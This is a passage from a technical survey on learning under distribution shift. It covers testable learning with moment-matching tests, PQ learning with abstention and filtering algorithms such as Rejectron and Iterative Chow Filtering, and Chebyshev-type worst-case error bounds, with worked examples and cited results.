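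The lemma needs the squared gap because the absolute difference of two polynomials is usually not a polynomial, so the matched moments do not determine its average. For example, a variable that is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability has mean 0 and variance 1. So does one that is 0 with probability 3/4 and $-2$ or 2 with probability 1/8 each, but their average absolute values are 1 and 1/2, respectively. This problem affects $r^--\hat r$, whose sign can change, but not $r^+-r^-$, which is never negative.

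A small squared gap is a stronger requirement than a small average gap. For the quartic pair above, converted to labels $-1$ and $1$, the squared gap is 1.29, far too large for the bound to be useful. The tolerance in the first step is also tiny, at $10^{-11}$ for ten features, $n=2$, $B=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$. Estimating a moment that precisely takes on the order of $10^{22}$ inputs.

### Which classes have an efficient learner

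The table lists the main results of Klivans and colleagues. An intersection of $k$ halfspaces labels an input positive only if it lies on the right side of all $k$ hyperplanes. The notation $\tilde O$ omits constant and logarithmic factors.

| Class | Source inputs | Allows $\lambda^*>0$ | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Any log-concave density with mean 0 and identity covariance | Yes | Polynomial in $N$ and $1/\alpha$ |
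| All halfspaces | Standard normal | No | $N^{O(\log(1/\alpha))}$ |
| All halfspaces | Standard normal, or uniform on $\{-1,1\}^N$ | Yes | $N^{\tilde O(1/\alpha^2)}$ |
| Intersections of $k$ halfspaces | Standard normal, or uniform on $\{-1,1\}^N$ | Yes | $N^{\tilde O(k^6/\alpha^2)}$ |
| Decision trees with $s$ leaves | Uniform on $\{-1,1\}^N$ | Yes | $N^{O(\log(s/\alpha))}$ |

Decision trees have the simplest proof. Cutting the tree at depth $n$ and putting the label $1$ at every cut gives $r^+$, and using $-1$ instead gives $r^-$. Each path from the root tests at most $n$ features, so each truncated tree is a polynomial of degree at most $n$. The two differ only on inputs that reach a cut, which have total probability at most $s2^{-n}$ under the uniform distribution. The squared gap is therefore at most $4s2^{-n}$, and each extra degree halves this bound.

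Running times of this kind are efficient only in theory. For trees with 100 leaves and $\alpha=0.1$, the published constants require $n=19$, and therefore moments up to order 38. With 100 features, there are about $1.3\cdot10^{28}$ such moments.

### A faster method for halfspaces

Moment matching alone cannot improve much on the third row of the table, because under a normal source the polynomials for a halfspace need a degree of order $1/\alpha^2$. The method behind the second row uses moments only where they work well, which lowers the exponent of $N$ from 400 to 3 at $\alpha=0.05$, ignoring constants.

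We first assume that both labels occur reasonably often in the source sample. The correct rule is the sign of $v\cdot x-\tau$ for an unknown direction $v$ and threshold $\tau$. The learner multiplies each source input by its label and averages the results. This average is zero in any direction perpendicular to $v$ and $0.8\,e^{-\tau^2/2}$ along $v$, so it points along $v$. The learner uses it to estimate $v$ and then picks the threshold that fits the source labels best.

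If both estimates are within $\beta$ of the truth, the classifier can mislabel only inputs whose score lies within $\beta(\|x\|+1)$ of the threshold. The learner counts the target inputs in this uncertain zone and rejects if there are too many. This requires no assumption about the target, because all halfspaces within $\beta$ of the estimates give the same label outside the zone.

If almost all source labels are the same, the sample contains too little information to find $v$. For example, in $N$ dimensions, halfspaces with a threshold of $\sqrt N$ agree almost everywhere on a normal source whatever their direction, but their uncertain zones together cover a constant share of all inputs. When almost all labels are the same, the learner therefore compares moments up to an order of about $\log(1/\alpha)$ and, if they match, outputs the common label for every input.

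Low orders are enough here because matched moments control the tails of a distribution far better than its centre. For example, if $\tau=3$, the rare label covers 0.135 per cent of a standard normal source. If the target matches all moments up to order 8, the average of $(v\cdot x)^8$ is 105 on both source and target, so by Markov's inequality at most $105/3^8$, or 1.6 per cent, of target inputs can have the rare label.

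A further improvement would be hard to find, because Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift*, proved a matching lower bound when $\alpha$ is below about $N^{-4}$. The bound holds for statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages. To prove it, they hide one direction in which the target matches many moments of the normal distribution but still has noticeable mass far out. They also showed that a single halfspace can be handled in polynomial time only if each label covers at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the source, and that for two halfspaces even this is not enough.

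For intersections of halfspaces through the origin that do satisfy it, the same work reduced the running time from $N^{\mathrm{poly}(k/\alpha)}$ to a polynomial in $N$ times $2^{\mathrm{poly}(k/\alpha)}$. The learner first finds a low-dimensional subspace that nearly contains the $k$ directions. It then lists finitely many candidate intersections in that subspace and keeps those with low source error. Finally, it checks on the target sample that the remaining candidates rarely disagree. One of them is close to the correct rule, so all of them have low target risk.

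### What no learner can achieve

Every guarantee above contains $\lambda^*$, and Klivans and colleagues prove that this term is unavoidable, again by reversing every target label. If the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner must accept and output a classifier close to the source rule. That classifier is wrong on almost every reversed label, while $\lambda^*$ is 1. A guarantee of $c\lambda^*+\alpha$ with $c<1$ is therefore impossible when $\alpha$ is small enough.

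For some classes, rejection does not help even when $\lambda^*=0$. A rule on $\{-1,1\}^N$ is monotone if raising a coordinate never changes the label from 1 to $-1$. Klivans and colleagues prove that, for large $N$ and $\alpha,\delta\le0.1$, every TDS learner for monotone rules needs at least $2^{0.04N}$ source inputs or as many target inputs, which is about a trillion when $N=1{,}000$. Without a shift, learning monotone rules takes roughly $2^{\sqrt N}$ time.

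The proof draws $2^{0.1N}$ random points and makes the target uniform on them. An input's correct label is 1 if it is at least as large as one of these points in every coordinate, and $-1$ otherwise, so all target labels are 1. But a random source input is at least as large as a given point with probability only $(3/4)^N$, so a source sample of the stated size almost certainly contains only the label $-1$. A target sample of that size almost certainly contains no repeated points, so it looks like a sample from the whole cube. The learner's data therefore look the same as when there is no shift and every label is $-1$. The learner has to accept in that case, so it also accepts here, and its classifier mislabels most target inputs.

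A similar construction gives the same lower bound for convex sets when the source distribution is normal. Both classes are rich enough to contain a rule that picks out the target inputs but is almost undetectable from the source sample.

### Moments weighted by the classifier's output

The first algorithm has to output the sign of a polynomial, and its test does not depend on the trained classifier. Chandrasekaran and colleagues remove both limitations. They fix the trained classifier $\hat f$ and test a localised discrepancy, which measures how much more often $\hat f$ disagrees with any other classifier $f$ in the class on the target than on the source. Besides the ordinary moments, their test compares the averages of $\hat f(x)$ times each monomial. Together, these comparisons amount to comparing moments separately for the inputs that $\hat f$ labels 1 and those it labels $-1$.

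The rate at which $f$ and $\hat f$ disagree on the target exceeds the rate on the source by at most half the average gap, $E_p[r^+-r^-]/2$. Where $\hat f=-1$, the disagreement equals $(1+f)/2$, which is at most $(1+r^+)/2$. Where $\hat f=1$, it equals $(1-f)/2$, which is at most $(1-r^-)/2$. The averages of these two upper bounds over their regions depend only on quantities that the test has compared, so they are the same for source and target. Their sum is at least the disagreement rate on the target, and it exceeds the rate on the source by at most half the average gap.

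This proof involves no squares, so it needs only a small average gap and moments up to order $n$ instead of $2n$. The target risk of $\hat f$ is at most its source risk plus $\lambda^*$ plus $\alpha$, without the factor of 32. $\hat f$ can come from any training method, including a neural network, provided the class contains a rule with low risk on both distributions.

For the reviews, this test would compare favourable kitchen reviews with favourable book reviews, and unfavourable with unfavourable. The simplest comparison uses the share of all reviews in each department that the classifier rates favourable. If this share is 50 per cent for books and 90 per cent for kitchen appliances, a test that compares the two shares rejects, even when the classifier rates the reviews in both departments correctly.

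The weaker requirement also allows guarantees for more classes. For a source uniform on $\{-1,1\}^N$, it covers logical circuits of constant depth, and the running time is exponentially shorter than the earlier bound for formulas. It also gives the first result for signs of quadratic polynomials, although the running time is $N^{\tilde O(1/\alpha^9)}$.

For intersections of $k$ halfspaces, Chandrasekaran and colleagues need only a much simpler test. Any intersection that nearly agrees with $\hat f$ on a normal source can differ from it only close to the boundary of $\hat f$ or far from the origin. The test therefore only has to check that few target inputs lie in either region, which takes time polynomial in $N$, $k$ and $1/\alpha$. Training still takes time exponential in $k^5/\alpha$, and the test works only when $\lambda^*$ is tiny, of order $e^{-k/\alpha}$ up to logarithms.

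### Neural networks

In *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) apply the approach to networks that predict a number instead of a label. They measure root-mean-square error, and their guarantee again consists of the best source error, the best joint error and $\alpha$.

A network's output usually varies smoothly, so a single polynomial, instead of a sandwiching pair, can stay close to it everywhere within a large ball. The polynomial may be far off outside the ball, but if the source has thin tails, matching moments ensure that the target has little mass there.

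When source inputs are bounded, a single matrix comparison can replace the separate comparison of each moment. Collect the monomials, or other features, in a vector $\phi(x)$, and let $M_p$ and $M_q$ be the averages of $\phi\phi^T$ on source and target. A function $c\cdot\phi$ has mean square $c^TM_pc$ on the source and $c^TM_qc$ on the target. If the second is at most $1+\rho$ times the first for every $c$, then the mean squared difference between any two such functions grows by at most that factor from source to target, however large their coefficients are. Kernel methods make this check feasible by building a short feature vector from the samples.

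The result is an algorithm for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units that runs in time polynomial in the number of features, the size of the labels and $1/\alpha$. It requires bounded source inputs on which low-degree polynomials rarely take extreme values, and constant limits on the network's parameters. Deeper networks take much longer. For networks with $t$ layers and general Lipschitz activations, whose outputs change at most as fast as their inputs, the running time contains $2^{t-1}/\alpha$ in an exponent, which is 5,120 for ten layers and $\alpha=0.1$.

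The target inputs remain unrestricted, but the target labels must have either bounded size or a bounded moment of order above 2. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that such a limit is unavoidable, since a few very large labels could otherwise dominate the squared error.

### Lower degrees

All running times from sandwiching depend on the degree $n$, since $N$ features have roughly $N^n$ moments. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2026) reduced the degree for several classes in *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*. The table compares their bounds with earlier ones for a standard normal source and a gap of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

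| Class | Earlier degree | New degree |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections of $k$ halfspaces | $k^6$ | $k^3$ |
| Any function of $k$ halfspaces | exponential in $k$ | $k^5$ |
| Convex sets that depend on $k$ dimensions | none | $k^5$ |
| Signs of degree-$a$ polynomials in $k$ dimensions | at least doubly exponential in $a$ | $a^6k^5$ |

The earlier method built one-dimensional polynomials for each halfspace and combined them by sums and products, but an arbitrary function of $k$ halfspaces can need exponentially many combinations. The new construction works with the whole region where $f=1$. It expands this region by a small distance $\rho$ and defines a function that falls steadily from 1 on the original region to $-1$ outside the expanded one. This function lies above $f$ and has slope at most $2/\rho$, so by a classical theorem of approximation theory, some polynomial is close to it within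 a ball of radius $R$. Adding a small constant and a high power of $2\|x\|/R$ keeps the polynomial above $f$ everywhere, because the power is negligible well inside the ball and dominates outside it. Shrinking the region instead of expanding it gives the lower polynomial.

The gap depends on how many source inputs lie near the boundary. If, for every $\rho$, at most a share $\sigma\rho$ of them lies within $\rho$ of the boundary, the degree for a normal source grows like $\sigma^2k^3$. For a single halfspace, $\sigma$ is about 0.8. For a function of $k$ halfspaces, it is at most $k$ times that, so the degree grows at most like $k^5$.

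The improvement reduces $k$ but does not change the accuracy. For a single halfspace, the general formula gives a degree of order $1/\alpha^4$, but order $1/\alpha^2$ is enough. The moment test is still impractical. With every hidden constant set to 1, the degree for a function of three halfspaces is 243, and 100 features have more than $10^{80}$ moments up to that order.

### What the source has to look like

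These guarantees require no entropy or smoothness condition on the target, but strong conditions on the source. The gap between two sandwiching polynomials, averaged over the source, is small only if few source inputs lie near the classifier's boundary or far out in the tails. For the earlier density with 90 per cent of its mass in a narrow spike just below the cut-off, the gap is close to 0.9, because a low-degree polynomial that is at least 1 above the cut-off cannot drop to 0 within the width of the spike.

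The sandwiching results therefore assume that the source distribution is normal, uniform on $\{-1,1\}^N$, or at least thin-tailed and not concentrated near the boundary. Engineers know the source distribution best and have its labels. For halfspaces through the origin, Klivans and colleagues point out that a learner can drop this assumption by also testing the source inputs, though it then rejects more often.

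The book reviews would fail such a test. Most of the 1,600 words and word pairs are missing from any one review, so most of their frequencies are zero, which is far from a normal distribution. Recording only whether each word occurs gives features with two values, but these would be uniformly distributed only if each word occurred in half of all reviews, independently of the others.

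## Rejecting inputs when moments disagree

The moment test in TDS learning rejects the whole target sample if any moment differs from the source's by more than a tiny tolerance. A few extreme inputs can greatly change the high moments. Suppose a feature is standard normal in the source, and the target is the same except that 0.1 per cent of its inputs have the value 10. In a sample of 5,000 reviews, that is five reviews, perhaps ones that repeat one word dozens of times.

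| Moment order | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 13 |
| 6 | 15 | 1,015 |
| 8 | 105 | 100,105 |

The total variation distance is only 0.001, so under covariate shift no classifier's risk changes by more than 0.1 percentage points. The test would still reject this target. For ten features and polynomials of degree 2, the algorithm of Klivans and colleagues had a tolerance of about $10^{-11}$, and putting a share of $2\cdot10^{-15}$ of inputs at the value 10 is enough to change the fourth moment by more than that. Their definition allows this, since a TDS learner doesn't have to accept unless source and target inputs have exactly the same distribution.

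### Tolerance and abstention

A tolerant TDS learner must accept, with high probability, whenever the total variation distance between the source and target input distributions is at most a chosen tolerance $\theta$. If it accepts, its classifier's target risk must stay below a stated limit. That limit generally must grow with $\theta$, because the inputs that changed may lie where the source has no labels.

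PQ learning gives up the all-or-nothing decision. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, defined it for a source $P$ and a target $Q$, which give it its name. The learner outputs a classifier $\hat f$ and a selector $a$, where $a(x)=1$ means that it classifies $x$ and $a(x)=0$ that it abstains. With high probability, the two must satisfy

$$E_q\big[a\,|\hat f-l_q|\big]\le\alpha,\qquad E_p[1-a]\le\eta.$$

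It may seem odd to limit rejections on the source when the user cares about the target. But a learner can always avoid errors by rejecting everything, and no learner can promise few rejections on a target that looks nothing like the source, as Kalai and Kanade (2021) explain in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*. The source limit still says something about the target:

$$E_q[1-a]\le\eta+\tfrac12\|p-q\|_{L^1}.$$

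If the learner rejects 1 per cent of book reviews and the total variation distance is 0.3, it rejects at most 31 per cent of kitchen reviews. Goldwasser and colleagues give a finer bound for inputs that are at most $\Lambda$ times as common in the target as in the source. Rejected inputs of this kind make up at most $\Lambda\eta$ of the target, which is 5 per cent for $\Lambda=5$.

The error limit $\alpha$ is a fraction of all target inputs, not just the accepted ones. If $\alpha$ is 5 per cent and the selector accepts a fifth of the target inputs, up to a quarter of the accepted inputs may be misclassified.

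A PQ learner also yields a tolerant TDS learner. The TDS learner runs the PQ learner, measures the fraction of the target sample that it rejects, and rejects the whole target if that fraction is clearly above $\eta+\theta$. Otherwise, using $\hat f$ on every input gives a target risk of at most about $\alpha+\eta+\theta$.

Goldwasser and colleagues also gave a PQ algorithm, Rejectron, that uses no moments. It trains $\hat f$ on the source, then searches the class for another classifier that agrees with $\hat f$ on the source sample but disagrees on many target inputs. It rejects the inputs on which the two disagree, and repeats until no such classifier is left. If the shift is covariate shift and the class contains a correct rule, that rule is itself a candidate, so the search cannot end while $\hat f$ is wrong on many accepted target inputs. For halfspaces with ten features, about 490,000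 inputs each from the source and the target are enough to meet an error limit of 10 per cent and a rejection limit of 5 per cent, with probability 95 per cent.

However, each round requires finding the classifier with the fewest errors on a data set that perhaps no classifier in the class fits perfectly. This is NP-hard even for very simple classes.

A cleverer algorithm can't easily avoid this either when the source is arbitrary. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that an efficient TDS learner for arbitrary sources can be converted into an efficient PQ learner. When the TDS learner rejects, it has distinguished two samples, which makes it possible to build a rule that distinguishes individual source and target inputs slightly better than chance. The conversion combines such rules to split the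 input space into regions where the TDS learner accepts, regions with almost only source inputs, and regions with almost only target inputs. The selector rejects the last kind.

As a result, TDS learning of halfspaces from arbitrary sources is at least as hard as ordinary learning of DNF formulas, which Klivans, Patel and colleagues call a long-standing open problem. A DNF formula is an "or" of several "and" conditions, such as "contains *refund* and *broken*, or contains *never* and *again*". Efficient methods therefore assume a well-behaved source.

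### Removing the inputs that inflate an average

Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, gave the first such methods for PQ learning and for tolerant TDS learning. They noticed that the proof for the moment test uses equal moments in one direction only. It needs the average squares of certain polynomials to be no larger on the target than on the source, and a constant factor does little harm. So they ask for a selector with

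$$E_q[a\,r^2]\le C\,E_p[r^2]\qquad\text{for every polynomial } r \text{ of degree at most } n.$$

With 0.1 per cent of inputs at the value 10 and $n=2$, the largest ratio of the two averages is 6.0. A limit of $C=10$ would thus let every input through. If the ratio is too large, a procedure called spectral outlier removal brings it down. Leaving out sampling errors, it works like this:

1. Among all polynomials whose square averages 1 on the source, find the one whose square contributes most to the average over the target, counting only inputs not yet rejected. This is an eigenvalue problem, hence the word "spectral".
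2. Stop if that contribution is at most $C$.
3. Otherwise, find a threshold $\tau$ such that the share of target inputs with $r^2>\tau$ is at least $C$ times the share of source inputs. Reject all inputs with $r^2>\tau$ and go back to step 1.

Such a threshold always exists. The average of $r^2$ is the integral over $\tau\ge0$ of the share of inputs with $r^2>\tau$, so if the target's share were below $C$ times the source's at every $\tau$, the target average would be below $C$.

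With $C=5$, the procedure does act on the example. The polynomial it finds is proportional to $1+10x+49.5(x^2-1)$, which is very large at $x=10$. Using the lowest qualifying threshold, the procedure removes every input at 10 and the most extreme 0.025 per cent of the normal distribution, then stops in the next round.

Little of the source is rejected because each rejected region contains at least $C$ times as much target mass as source mass. Each region therefore adds at least $C-1$ times its source mass to the total variation distance. Over all rounds, the rejected share of the source is at most that distance divided by $C-1$. In the example this is $0.001/4$, the 0.025 per cent above.

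The published version first discards inputs at which some polynomial is very large, and its constants are larger. For a rejection limit of $\eta$, its $C$ is $400/\eta$. Fitting a polynomial to the source labels by least squares then gives a target error on accepted inputs of at most a constant times $\lambda^*/\eta$, plus $\alpha$.

The target inputs can be arbitrary, even chosen by an adversary. The source must have thin tails, and the class must have sandwiching polynomials with bounded coefficients and an average squared gap of order $\alpha\eta$. Goel and colleagues apply this to sources that are standard normal or uniform on $\{-1,1\}^N$.

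For halfspaces with a standard normal source and no label noise, the running time is $N^{O(\log(1/\alpha))}$ when $\eta=\alpha$, the same form as for TDS learning. With noise it is $N^{\tilde O(1/\alpha^4)}$, compared with $N^{\tilde O(1/\alpha^2)}$ for tolerant TDS learning, because the gap has to shrink with $\eta$ as well as $\alpha$. For halfspaces through the origin with no noise, the selector only has to reject the uncertain zone around the estimated boundary, so constructing it takes polynomial time and requires no target inputs.

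Their tolerant TDS learner limits risk to a constant times $\lambda^*$, plus $2\theta+\alpha$. It also accepts any target whose density is nowhere more than twice the source's. For example, if the source is uniform on $[0,1]$, the learner accepts a target with density $2x$, even though the total variation distance between the two is 0.25.

### Iterative Chow Filtering

A small average squared gap is a strong requirement. For DNF formulas of size $s$, the best known polynomials with a small average squared gap have degree that grows like a power of $s$, whereas a small average gap takes only a power of $\log s$. The earlier test for localised discrepancy, which compares moments weighted by the classifier's output, needs only a small average gap, but it rejects whole targets. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*,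 extended the idea to single inputs. Chow parameters, named after C. K. Chow, who studied them in 1961, are the averages of a classifier's output times each monomial.

Rejecting target inputs cannot always make the weighted moments match, even when the source covers the whole target and there is no reason to reject any. Let the source be uniform on $[-1,1]$, the target uniform on $[0,1]$, and let $\hat f(x)$ be 1 for $x \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. A selector $a$ that may reject at most 5 per cent of the source rejects at most 10 per cent of the target. The average of $a\hat f$ on the target is then at least 0.9, but the average of $\hat f$ on the source is 0.5, so no permitted selector can make the two match.

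Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore require only that, for every polynomial $r\ge0$ of degree at most $n$,

$$E_q[a\hat f r]\le R\,E_p[\hat f r],\qquad E_q[a(1-\hat f)r]\le R\,E_p[(1-\hat f)r].$$

In the example, this holds with $R=2$ and no rejections, because the target density is twice the source density on $[0,1]$ and zero elsewhere.

The proof is the same as for localised discrepancy, with an extra factor $R$. Let the labels be 0 and 1, and let $f$ be the classifier in the class that attains $\lambda^*$, with sandwiching polynomials $r^-\le f\le r^+$. Both $1-r^-$ and $r^+$ are nonnegative, so the two inequalities apply to them. The rate at which $\hat f$ and $f$ disagree on accepted target inputs is therefore at most $R$ times the sum of their source disagreement rate and the average gap $E_p[r^+-r^-]$. The polynomials' coefficients can be arbitrarily large.

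The algorithm gets there by filtering:

1. Fit a polynomial to the source labels, minimising the average absolute error, and turn it into a classifier $\hat f$.
2. Collect the polynomials $r$ for which $\hat f|r|$ has a tiny average on the source sample, and do the same with $1-\hat f$ in place of $\hat f$. Reject target inputs at which one of these products is enormous.
3. Search both collections for the polynomial whose product with $\hat f$ or $1-\hat f$ has the largest average on the target, counting only inputs not yet rejected. Stop if this average is small.
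4. Otherwise, find a threshold that the product's absolute value exceeds on at least $R$ times as much of the target as of the source. Reject those inputs and return to step 3.

Standard methods efficiently solve the convex optimisation problem in step 3. Every round removes at least a fixed share of the target sample, so the number of rounds is bounded regardless of sample size. Each rejected region's share of the target is at least $R$ times its share of the source. The target shares add up to at most 1, so the total rejected source share is at most about $1/R$.

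### What the guarantee costs

Setting $R=1/\eta$ gives the theorem. Let $\lambda_p$ and $\lambda_q$ be the source and target parts of $\lambda^*$, and $\mathrm{opt}_p$ the lowest source risk in the class. With high probability, the selector rejects at most a share $\eta$ of the source, and

$$E_q\big[a\,|\hat f-l_q|\big]\le\lambda_q+\frac{\lambda_p+\mathrm{opt}_p}{\eta}+\alpha.$$

Allowing fewer rejections therefore raises the error limit. The table leaves out $\alpha$ and sets $\lambda_p$, $\lambda_q$ and $\mathrm{opt}_p$ all to the same value.

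| Rejection limit $\eta$ | Error limit if all three are 1 per cent | Error limit if all three are 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 41 per cent | 4.1 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 21 per cent | 2.1 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 11 per cent | 1.1 per cent |

A better algorithm could not remove this trade-off. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed simple cases in which every PQ learner has an error or rejection rate of order $\sqrt{\lambda_p}$, which is around 10 per cent if $\lambda_p$ is 1 per cent. Reviews on which people disagree would substantially raise the error limit even for a modest rejection limit. If some classifier in the class makes no mistakes on either distribution, the error limit is $\alpha$, and reducing $\eta$ only increases the running time.

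For tolerant TDS learning, the same filter gives a risk bound of $\lambda^*+\mathrm{opt}_p+4\sqrt\theta+\alpha$. The bound has no unknown constant in front of $\lambda^*$, but for small $\theta$ its dependence on the tolerance is worse than in the bound of Goel and colleagues.

The main gain is in running time. Chandrasekaran and colleagues compare their PQ learner with the best earlier ones for fixed error and rejection limits:

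| Class | Source inputs | Earlier running time | With Chow filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNF formulas of size $s$ | Uniform on $\{-1,1\}^N$ | $N^{\tilde O(\sqrt s)}$ | $N^{O(\log^2 s)}$ |
| Signs of quadratic polynomials | Uniform on $\{-1,1\}^N$ | $2^{O(N)}$ | Polynomial in $N$ |
| Any function of a fixed number of halfspaces | Log-concave, mean 0, identity covariance | None | Polynomial in $N$ |

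For DNF formulas, this essentially matches what is known for learning without shift. The practical gains are less impressive. If we set every hidden factor to 1 and use natural logarithms, the new exponent for DNF formulas is smaller than the old one only when $s$ is above about 5,500. For signs of quadratic polynomials, the degree is of order $1/(\alpha\eta)^9$. When $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are both 10 per cent, that is $10^{18}$, so the exponential method would be faster for any realistic number of features.

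### Trials on real data

Goel et al. and Chandrasekaran et al. prove theorems about idealised sources but report no experiments, and nobody seems to have run either filter on real data. Size alone would be a problem for the 1,600 review features, because a polynomial of degree 2 already has about 1.28 million coefficients and the matrix in the eigenvalue problem would have 1.6 trillion entries.

Some experiments have tested PQ methods that don't use moments. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on a mix of lower-case and capital letters. A variant of Rejectron that ignores the labels when choosing what to reject was highly accurate on the letters it kept, and most of its rejections were capitals.

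Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned Rejectron into a practical alarm called the Detectron. They train extra classifiers to agree with the deployed one on source data but disagree with it on a small batch of target inputs. The alarm goes off if this training produces more disagreement on the target batch than it does on a batch of fresh source inputs. One method they compared the Detectron with is the maximum mean discrepancy with a learned kernel, which is related to the moment test. The table shows how often each of the two detected a real shift from 50 target inputs, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

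| Target data | Detectron | Maximum mean discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs of the same ten kinds of object | 92 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 100 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Heart-disease records from other health systems | 100 per cent | 27 per cent |

On the photographs, the kernel test did no better than chance. This supports testing for the shifts that matter to the classifier, as Chow filtering does, rather than for any difference in the inputs. But the Detectron tests a whole batch and does not bound the target risk.

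Rejected inputs can also come mainly from one group of people. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained a model on photographs of light-skinned celebrities, the Detectron quickly raised an alarm on photographs of other people. The researchers warn that such alarms don't excuse a failure to collect more diverse data, and Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using PQ learning at all in cases like this.

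## The worst error over all distributions with given moments

One can compute the largest error among all distributions with a given list of moments, instead of testing the target or rejecting inputs. The calculation needs no condition on entropy or smoothness, and the distributions do not need to have densities.

If the list contains only moments of the inputs, the bound is often useless, because the target risk can reach 1 at any moment order, as the alternating densities showed. The bound is much better if the list describes each class separately, for example by the mean and variance of the classifier's score among unfavourable kitchen reviews. Such moments require target labels, so these methods need more information than the shop has.

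### The one-sided Chebyshev bound

A linear classifier computes a score, which is a weighted sum of the features, and outputs 1 if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose the mean score of unfavourable reviews lies $d$ standard deviations below the threshold. Let $z$ be a review's score measured in standard deviations from that mean, so that $z$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The classifier mislabels the review when $z\ge d$, and for every distribution of scores

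$$P(z\ge d)\le\frac{1}{1+d^2}.$$

To prove this, consider the quadratic

$$g(z)=\Big(\frac{dz+1}{d^2+1}\Big)^2.$$

The quadratic $(dz+1)^2/(d^2+1)^2$ is never negative, and it is at least 1 when $z\ge d$, so its average is at least the probability of an error. Since $z$ has mean 0 and $z^2$ has mean 1, that average is $(d^2+1)/(d^2+1)^2 = 1/(d^2+1)$, which is the bound. Marshall and Olkin (1960) showed in *A One-Sided Inequality of the Chebyshev Type* that the same technique works for several variables. Bertsimas and Popescu (1999), in *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory*, trace the bound itself back at least to an exercise in a 1937 textbook.

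No smaller bound is possible. If a share $1/(1+d^2)$ of the reviews is at $z=d$ and the rest are at $z=-1/d$, the distribution has mean 0 and variance 1, and its error probability equals the bound. For $d=3$, a tenth of the reviews are exactly at the threshold and the others are a third of a standard deviation below the mean.

| Distance $d$ | Largest error, any distribution | Largest error, distributions with a single peak | Error for a normal distribution |
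|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.089 | 0.023 |
| 2.5 | 0.138 | 0.061 | 0.0062 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.044 | 0.00135 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.017 | 0.0000003 |

If a shift moves the mean half a standard deviation closer to the threshold, from $d=3$ to $d=2.5$, the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.138. For normal scores the error would more than quadruple, but only to 0.0062.

The bound is so far above the normal error because it must also hold for the two-point distribution. *Generalized Gauss Inequalities via Semidefinite Programming* criticises Chebyshev-type bounds as overly conservative because their worst-case distributions are discrete. Assuming that the scores have a single peak reduces the bound to four ninths of its value for any $d$ above about 1.3. This assumption is mild, but it still needs to be justified for the target distribution.

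With several features, the bound depends on their covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Bertsimas and Popescu prove that if a class has mean $\mu$, the largest possible probability of a convex region $S$ is again $1/(1+d^2)$, where now

$$d^2=\inf_{x\in S}\,(x-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

They credit Marshall and Olkin with an equivalent formula. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the classifier errs when their sum is at least 4. The largest possible error is 0.11 if the features are uncorrelated, 0.16 if their correlation is 0.5, and 0.06 if it is $-0.5$. We could not distinguish these cases from the moments of each feature alone.

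### Choosing the classifier with the smallest worst case

A training algorithm can use this bound to choose the classifier. Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, in *Minimax Probability Machine*, look for the linear boundary whose worst-case error is smallest, given the mean and covariance matrix of each class. Let the classes have means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, and let $s_0(w)$ and $s_1(w)$ be the standard deviations of their scores under the weights $w$. The best threshold lies equally many standard deviations from both class means, and that number is

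$$d=\frac{w\cdot(\mu_1-\mu_0)}{s_0(w)+s_1(w)}.$$

The method maximises $d$ over $w$. Rescaling $w$ does not change $d$, so one can fix the numerator at 1 and minimise the denominator. This is a convex problem that standard software solves quickly. With a single feature, class means of 0 and 6 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the threshold is at 2 and $d$ is 2. Each class then has an error of at most 0.2, so the risk is at most 0.2 however common each class is.

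If both classes were normal, the same boundary would be optimal, but the error would be 0.023. The pessimism therefore affects the guarantee much more than the choice of classifier. Lanckriet and colleagues' experiments with linear boundaries show a similar gap:

| Data | Guaranteed limit on the error, per cent | Error on test data, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial normal classes | 19.8 | 4.0 |
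| Breast cancer | 15.6 | 2.8 |
| Radar signals | 36.7 | 14.6 |
| Diabetes | 68.8 | 26.2 |
| Sonar signals | 37.6 | 24.9 |

Using a Gaussian kernel to produce curved boundaries lowered the limit for the sonar data to 12.9 per cent, with a test error of 10.2 per cent. But these limits are calculated as if the estimated means and covariances were exact, which is risky when a kernel creates more features than there are training examples. The longer version, *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002), allows for estimation errors by making a simple change to the input data.

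### More moments

Higher moments tighten the bound, but they make the right polynomial difficult to find by hand. Bertsimas and Popescu use a computer to find the polynomial $g$ with the smallest average among those of degree at most $k$ that are nonnegative everywhere and at least 1 where the classifier errs. That average depends only on the first $k$ moments. The idea is the same as for the upper of two sandwiching polynomials, but the computer chooses $g$ for one particular list of moments.

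The search is feasible for a single score because nonnegativity is easy to express. A polynomial $g$ of degree $2k$ is nonnegative on the whole line exactly when

$$g(z)=v^TXv,\qquad v=(1,z,z^2,\dots,z^k),$$

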